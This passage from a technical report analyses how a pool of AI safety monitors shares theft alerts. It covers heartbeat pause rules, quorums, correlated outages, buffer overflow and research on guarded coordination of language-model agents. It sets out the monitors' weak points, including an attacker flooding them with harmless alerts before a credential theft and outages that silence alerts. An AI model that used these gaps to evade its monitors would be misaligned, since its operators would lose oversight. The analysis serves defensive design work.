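The monitors can also forward the alert to each other. If monitor 1 sends one copy to each of the other four monitors, and each one that receives this copy forwards it once to the other three, all four have the alert with probability 0.998. This takes 14.8 messages on average. Sending four direct copies to each monitor takes 16 messages and is more reliable, as long as monitor 1 and its links keep working.

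A quorum of three is much easier to reach. Monitor 1 already has the alert, so only two of the other four need to receive it. After one broadcast, the probability of this is

1 − 0.1⁴ − 4 × 0.9 × 0.1³ = 0.9963.

One broadcast therefore reaches a quorum about as reliably as three broadcasts reach everyone. But monitor 1 must also hear back from two monitors before it can act on the quorum. A message and its reply both arrive with probability 0.81, so the first attempt succeeds with probability 0.976. A second attempt raises this to more than 0.999.

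### Pausing when a monitor goes silent

In the default pause described earlier, each monitor sends "OK" to all the others once a second, and a single missed "OK" pauses the pool. Five monitors send 20 of these messages a second. At 10% loss, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the 20 is lost, so the pool would probably pause in its first second.

A common remedy is to wait for several missed heartbeats in a row. On one link, the network drops three given heartbeats with probability 0.001, but a new window of three ends every second on every link, so such a run has many chances to occur. If p is the loss rate, a run of k losses takes on average (1 − pᵏ)/(pᵏ(1 − p)) heartbeats to occur, which is 1,110 for p = 0.1 and k = 3.

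| Missed heartbeats before a pause | Average time between false pauses, one link | Average time between false pauses, all 20 links |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18.5 minutes | 56 seconds |
| 5 | 31 hours | 93 minutes |
| 7 | 129 days | 6.4 days |
| 8 | 3.5 years | 64 days |

Waiting for one more missed heartbeat before pausing makes false pauses ten times rarer but delays the detection of a real failure by one second. Sending heartbeats more often also helps, as *AllConcur* (2016) notes for heartbeats that may arrive late. If the monitors send two a second and pause after six misses, they still detect a failure within about three seconds, but the pool pauses falsely once every 7.7 hours instead of once a minute.

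How much a false pause matters also depends on how long it lasts. *Quality of Service of an Asynchronous Crash-Recovery Leader Election Algorithm* (2017) lists three standard measures of a failure detector: how quickly it notices a crash, how much time passes between its mistakes, and how long it takes to correct one. With the three-miss rule, the pool is paused 2% of the time if agents restart as soon as the next heartbeat arrives, but more than 90% of the time if they must wait ten minutes for a person to approve each restart.

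Real networks are less regular than this. *Which ◇P Algorithm is Suitable for You?* (Wang, Schiller and Chiasserini, 2026) compared 13 failure detectors on a test network in which one machine watched three others. One of the simplest counts missed heartbeats up to a fixed limit, much like the rule above. No detector was best in every setting. When detection could take half a second, a detector that tracks both recent and long-term delays was best in 12 of 16 comparisons. With stricter limits, the best choice depended more on the setting and on which errors mattered most. Operators would have to repeat such a comparison on their own networks.

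The ten-second permissions from the quorum protocol avoid most false pauses. Each monitor needs two of the other four to renew its permission, and one attempt fails with probability 0.024. If it tries once a second, its permission runs out only after about ten failures in a row, which has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. In practice, only a real outage or several crashes would stop its agents. But the rest of the pool keeps running when one monitor goes silent, so a monitor that detects a theft has to send an alert to stop the others.

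### What a shared outage does to these figures

The calculations so far assume that messages get lost independently. *Robust Failure Detection Architecture for Large Scale Distributed Systems* (2009) points out that losses in practice tend to come in bursts.

Suppose all messages pass through one router that is down 1% of the time, and each outage lasts long enough to lose every copy of an alert. The rest of the time, the network drops each message independently with probability 1/11, so the overall loss rate is still 10%. The last column shows the extreme case in which the router causes all losses and is down 10% of the time.

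| Design | Independent losses | Router down 1% of the time | Router down 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy each, all four receive it | 65.6% | 67.6% | 90% |
| One copy each, at least two receive it | 99.6% | 98.7% | 90% |
| Three copies each, all four receive it | 99.6% | 98.7% | 90% |
| Ten copies each, all four receive it | Nearly 100% | 99.0% | 90% |

A brief outage raises the failure rate of the three-copy design from 0.4% to 1.3%. Ten copies would fail about four times in ten billion thefts if losses were independent, but with the router they fail once in a hundred. An operator who had measured only the average loss rate could not tell which column applied.

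Sending more copies at once cannot solve this problem. Monitor 1 could spread the copies over a period longer than a typical outage, but that would give the thief more time. It could also send some copies over a second network that does not use the router. Heartbeats have the same weakness. At one heartbeat a second, a one-minute outage causes 60 misses in a row, which would trigger any rule that pauses the pool after fewer misses. That pause may be justified, since the monitors cannot coordinate during the outage.

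### When alerts arrive faster than a monitor can handle them

An alert that arrives can still get lost if the recipient has no room for it. Suppose monitor 2 can hold eight alerts, including the one it is working on, and rejects new ones when full. It takes an average of ten seconds to handle an alert. Queueing theorists call this an M/M/1/8 queue. The two Ms mean that arrival times and handling times are both random, in the sense that knowing how long ago the last alert arrived doesn't help predict when the next will. The 1 is the number of alerts the monitor handles at a time, and the 8 is the number it can hold.

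Let ρ be the load, the rate at which alerts arrive divided by the rate at which the monitor can handle them. In the long run, the number of alerts in the buffer rises from n to n + 1 as often as it falls from n + 1 to n. This makes n + 1 alerts ρ times as likely as n, so the probability that the buffer is full is

ρ⁸/(1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρ⁸).

Since alerts arrive at random, this is also the share that monitor 2 rejects.

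| Load | Alerts arriving per minute | Share rejected | Rejected per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 0.2% | 8 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 3.9% | 268 |
| 100% | 6 | 11.1% | 960 |
| 200% | 12 | 50.1% | 8,657 |

At 80% load, monitor 2 is idle almost a quarter of the time and still rejects 268 alerts a day, because random arrivals sometimes bunch together. It would need 24 places to reject fewer than one alert in a thousand. Real alerts probably bunch even more, since one attack can set off many at once. If 20 alerts reach an empty buffer within a second, the monitor has to reject about 12 of them, however low the average load is. An attacker could also trigger a stream of harmless alerts just before stealing a credential.

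### What to discard when the buffer is full

When the buffer is full, the operator can have it reject new alerts or, as the simplest alternative, delete the oldest one to make room. In this model both policies lose the same number of alerts, since the buffer is full equally often, but they lose different ones. Deleting the oldest removes the theft alert if a flood of minor alerts follows it, whereas rejecting new alerts loses the theft alert if it arrives after the flood.

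The sender of a deleted alert doesn't learn of the loss. It has already received an acknowledgement, so it will not send the alert again. If the alert is rejected instead, the sender gets either a refusal or no reply, and in both cases it can try later. Kekatos and colleagues describe the same choice between dropping the oldest evidence without notice and openly refusing new evidence, and point out that only refusal preserves the numbering needed to detect missing events. The sender should wait before trying again because, at ten seconds per alert, a buffer that was full a moment ago is probably still full.

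Merging duplicate alerts reduces a monitor's load. Suppose monitor 2 runs at 30% load when each alert arrives exactly once, and rejects only 0.005% of alerts. If other monitors send every alert three times to guard against network losses, 2.7 copies arrive on average, and the load rises to 81%. The buffer then rejects about 4% of what arrives, and monitor 2 spends most of its working time on repeats. If a program discards repeats before they take up a place in the buffer, the load stays at 30%.

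The program should recognise repeats by an identification number, because matching them by content could merge two thefts that look alike. Kekatos and colleagues' software uses such identifiers so that a repeated event cannot inflate a count. If a report of 250 exported records were counted twice, the total would appear to be 500.

A monitor could also store a single flag that means "alert active". Setting it again has no effect, so it never overflows. But the flag does not identify the credential, and if two thefts are under way, whoever resolves the first may clear the flag for both. Storing two numbers per monitor would prevent that mistaken clearing. For example, "latest alert 7, resolved up to 5" means that alerts 6 and 7 are still open, provided the monitor resolves its alerts in order.

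| Policy | Theft alert arrives before a flood | Theft alert arrives during a flood | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the oldest | Lost | Kept at first, perhaps lost later | The sender does not know about the loss |
| Reject new alerts | Kept | Rejected, but the sender can retry | The sender must store the alert |
| Merge duplicates | Kept if the flood consists of repeats | Kept if the flood consists of repeats | Does not help if every alert is different |
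| One flag | Flag stays set | Flag is set | No details, and easy to clear by mistake |

These methods work well together. Each monitor can keep its own open alerts, add the two numbers to every heartbeat, and send details in a separate message that the recipient may reject. The heartbeats then repeat the warning every second without extra messages. After five seconds, there is a 0.99996 probability that all four other monitors know an alert is open. A summary took 24 bytes in Kekatos and colleagues' tests, so if the heartbeats were the same size, the whole pool would send 480 bytes a second.

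### Weighing false pauses against missed thefts

The right limit on missed heartbeats depends on what each kind of error costs. Suppose a false pause costs $20, an attacker silences a monitor once a month, and each second before the others notice costs $100, or about $3.30 a day on average. Raising the limit from six misses to seven adds a second of delay but cuts the cost of false pauses from $31 to about $3 a day, which is well worth it. Raising it to eight saves only another $2.80 a day, less than the $3.30 that the extra second costs. Seven is the best limit with these figures, as long as heartbeat losses are independent.

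A similar calculation shows when to pause on an alert that might be false. If an unnecessary pause costs $50 and a missed theft costs $10,000, pausing is worthwhile when the probability of a real theft is above 50/10,050, or about 0.5%. With costs this unequal, it makes sense to pause unless somebody can show that the alert is false. OpenAI's 30-minute rule requires this, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes it.

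For the stolen credential, the figures suggest a different design for each response.

| Response | Suitable design | Result with 10% independent loss | During a long outage between monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke the credential | Monitor 1 acts alone | Needs no message to another monitor | Still works if monitor 1 can reach the login system |
| Change the encryption key | Open alerts listed in every heartbeat | All monitors know within five seconds in 99.996% of thefts | The remaining monitors change keys when it ends |
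| Move to the backup | Quorum of three with ten-second permissions | First attempt succeeds in 97.6% of thefts, and no split occurs | Agents stay paused until it ends |

Sending three copies of the alert and switching databases at an agreed time would be simpler than using a quorum, but it would split the pool in one of every 250 thefts. Even an operator who can merge a few seconds of conflicting records may prefer the quorum, because a monitor that misses the alert can stay on the old database for much longer.

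### Taking coordination out of the language model

In all of these designs, ordinary programs count, number and resend the messages, and the language model only has to judge whether something is dangerous. Several researchers propose going further by having ordinary software control the whole exchange between agents.

Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, let a developer write one plan for the whole group. A message sequence chart is a diagram with a vertical line for each participant and an arrow for each message. Their software, ZipperGen, turns a plan of this kind into a separate program for each agent:

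1. The plan lists who sends what to whom. It treats each call to a language model as a step with an unpredictable result.
2. Every choice and every loop has one owner. For example, monitor 1 alone might decide whether there has been a theft.
3. When the owner decides, its program tells all the agents involved in what follows. Each agent then knows which messages to wait for.

The third step prevents a common mistake. Suppose monitor 2 collects a risk review and a backup test from two other monitors, but the review takes place only in some runs. If monitor 2 processed whatever arrived first, it could receive the test result and continue without knowing that a review was still coming.

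Bollig and colleagues prove that the resulting programs are deadlock-free, meaning that the agents can always finish from any point they reach, and a proof-checking program has verified their proofs. The proofs assume that every message arrives in order and that every run ends. Suppose the five monitors follow a plan in which monitor 1 announces its decision to the other four, each of them reports that it is ready, and monitor 1 then orders the move. If each message has a 10% chance of being lost, all 12 messages arrive in only 28% of runs. In the other runs, some monitor waits for a message that never comes, unless a protocol resends lost messages. A language model that never returns an answer would also block the plan, and Bollig and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

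They also tested whether a language model could write such a plan. Six models, all now old, had to divide an arithmetic problem among three calculators. Each model had ten runs, with up to eight attempts per run. GPT-4.1 produced a valid plan on the first attempt every time, but only six of its ten plans gave the correct answer. Three models never produced a valid plan, and the software rejected their attempts before running them. The software can therefore stop a badly formed plan but can't detect a well-formed one that does the wrong thing.

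In *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues (2026) propose that a program keep an exact record of what each agent knows. A language model proposes an action, and a second program, the guard, permits it only if the record meets the action's conditions, regardless of the model's confidence. For example, the guard could let monitor 1 contact monitor 2 only if monitor 2 does not yet have the alert. After that contact, the record changes, and the guard rejects a second attempt.

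Nasiri and colleagues sketch proofs for a simple case in which agents exchange everything they know in pairs and no call fails. In this case, a program can always determine whether the guard should permit a call if the condition has the form "monitor 1 knows that monitor 2 has the alert". The result does not cover "monitor 1 knows that monitor 2 knows that monitor 3 has the alert", or common knowledge, so it does not yet apply to the knowledge that a simultaneous move requires. They also bound the average delay. If four useful calls remain, the model proposes the next useful one at least a fifth of the time, and no other proposal undoes progress, the group finishes after at most 20 proposals on average.

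No working version exists yet, and the hardest part may be keeping the record accurate. If monitor 1 sends an alert and the network drops it, a guard that recorded the alert as delivered would permit actions that depend on knowledge monitor 2 does not have. On an unreliable channel, the guard would have to wait for an acknowledgement before recording an alert as delivered.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that developers should specify coordination separately from the agents and from the information the agents can use. The specification would cover who takes part, who may message whom, who decides, when agents act, how the system combines their answers, when it stops, and what happens if an agent fails to respond. An operator could then change a rule without rewriting the agents.

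In a test of the idea, Claude Opus 4.6 had the same tools and the same 100 prediction-market questions throughout, and only the coordination changed. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

| Coordination | Brier score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Three stages, each using the previous one's work | 0.153 | $0.36 |
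| Three independent forecasts, averaged | 0.159 | $0.10 |
| A planner directs three specialists | 0.162 | $0.31 |
| Agents criticise one another and revise | 0.170 | $0.23 |
| Agents revise until they nearly agree | 0.181 | $0.10 |
| The market's own price | 0.152 | |

The group that had to agree did worst. But no difference between any two designs was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that it would take about 500 questions to confirm that group's poor result. The differences in cost are much clearer. Averaging independent forecasts cost less than a third as much as the best-scoring design and did almost as well.

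The experiment has little bearing on alerts, because forecasters do not have to act together, but it does raise a problem for monitors that vote. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov warn that if agents make the same errors, combining their answers produces a confident mistake. If five copies of one model misread the same log entry, a vote among them will not correct the error, just as sending a message five times through the same broken router will not get it delivered.

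Their list is useful even without the experimental results, because developers often fail to specify the last item, what happens when an agent doesn't respond. For the backup move, the specification would have to cover what monitor 4 does if it receives the alert but never hears whether the others have agreed to move. With the quorum design, monitor 4's agents stay paused while it asks the other monitors for the decision.
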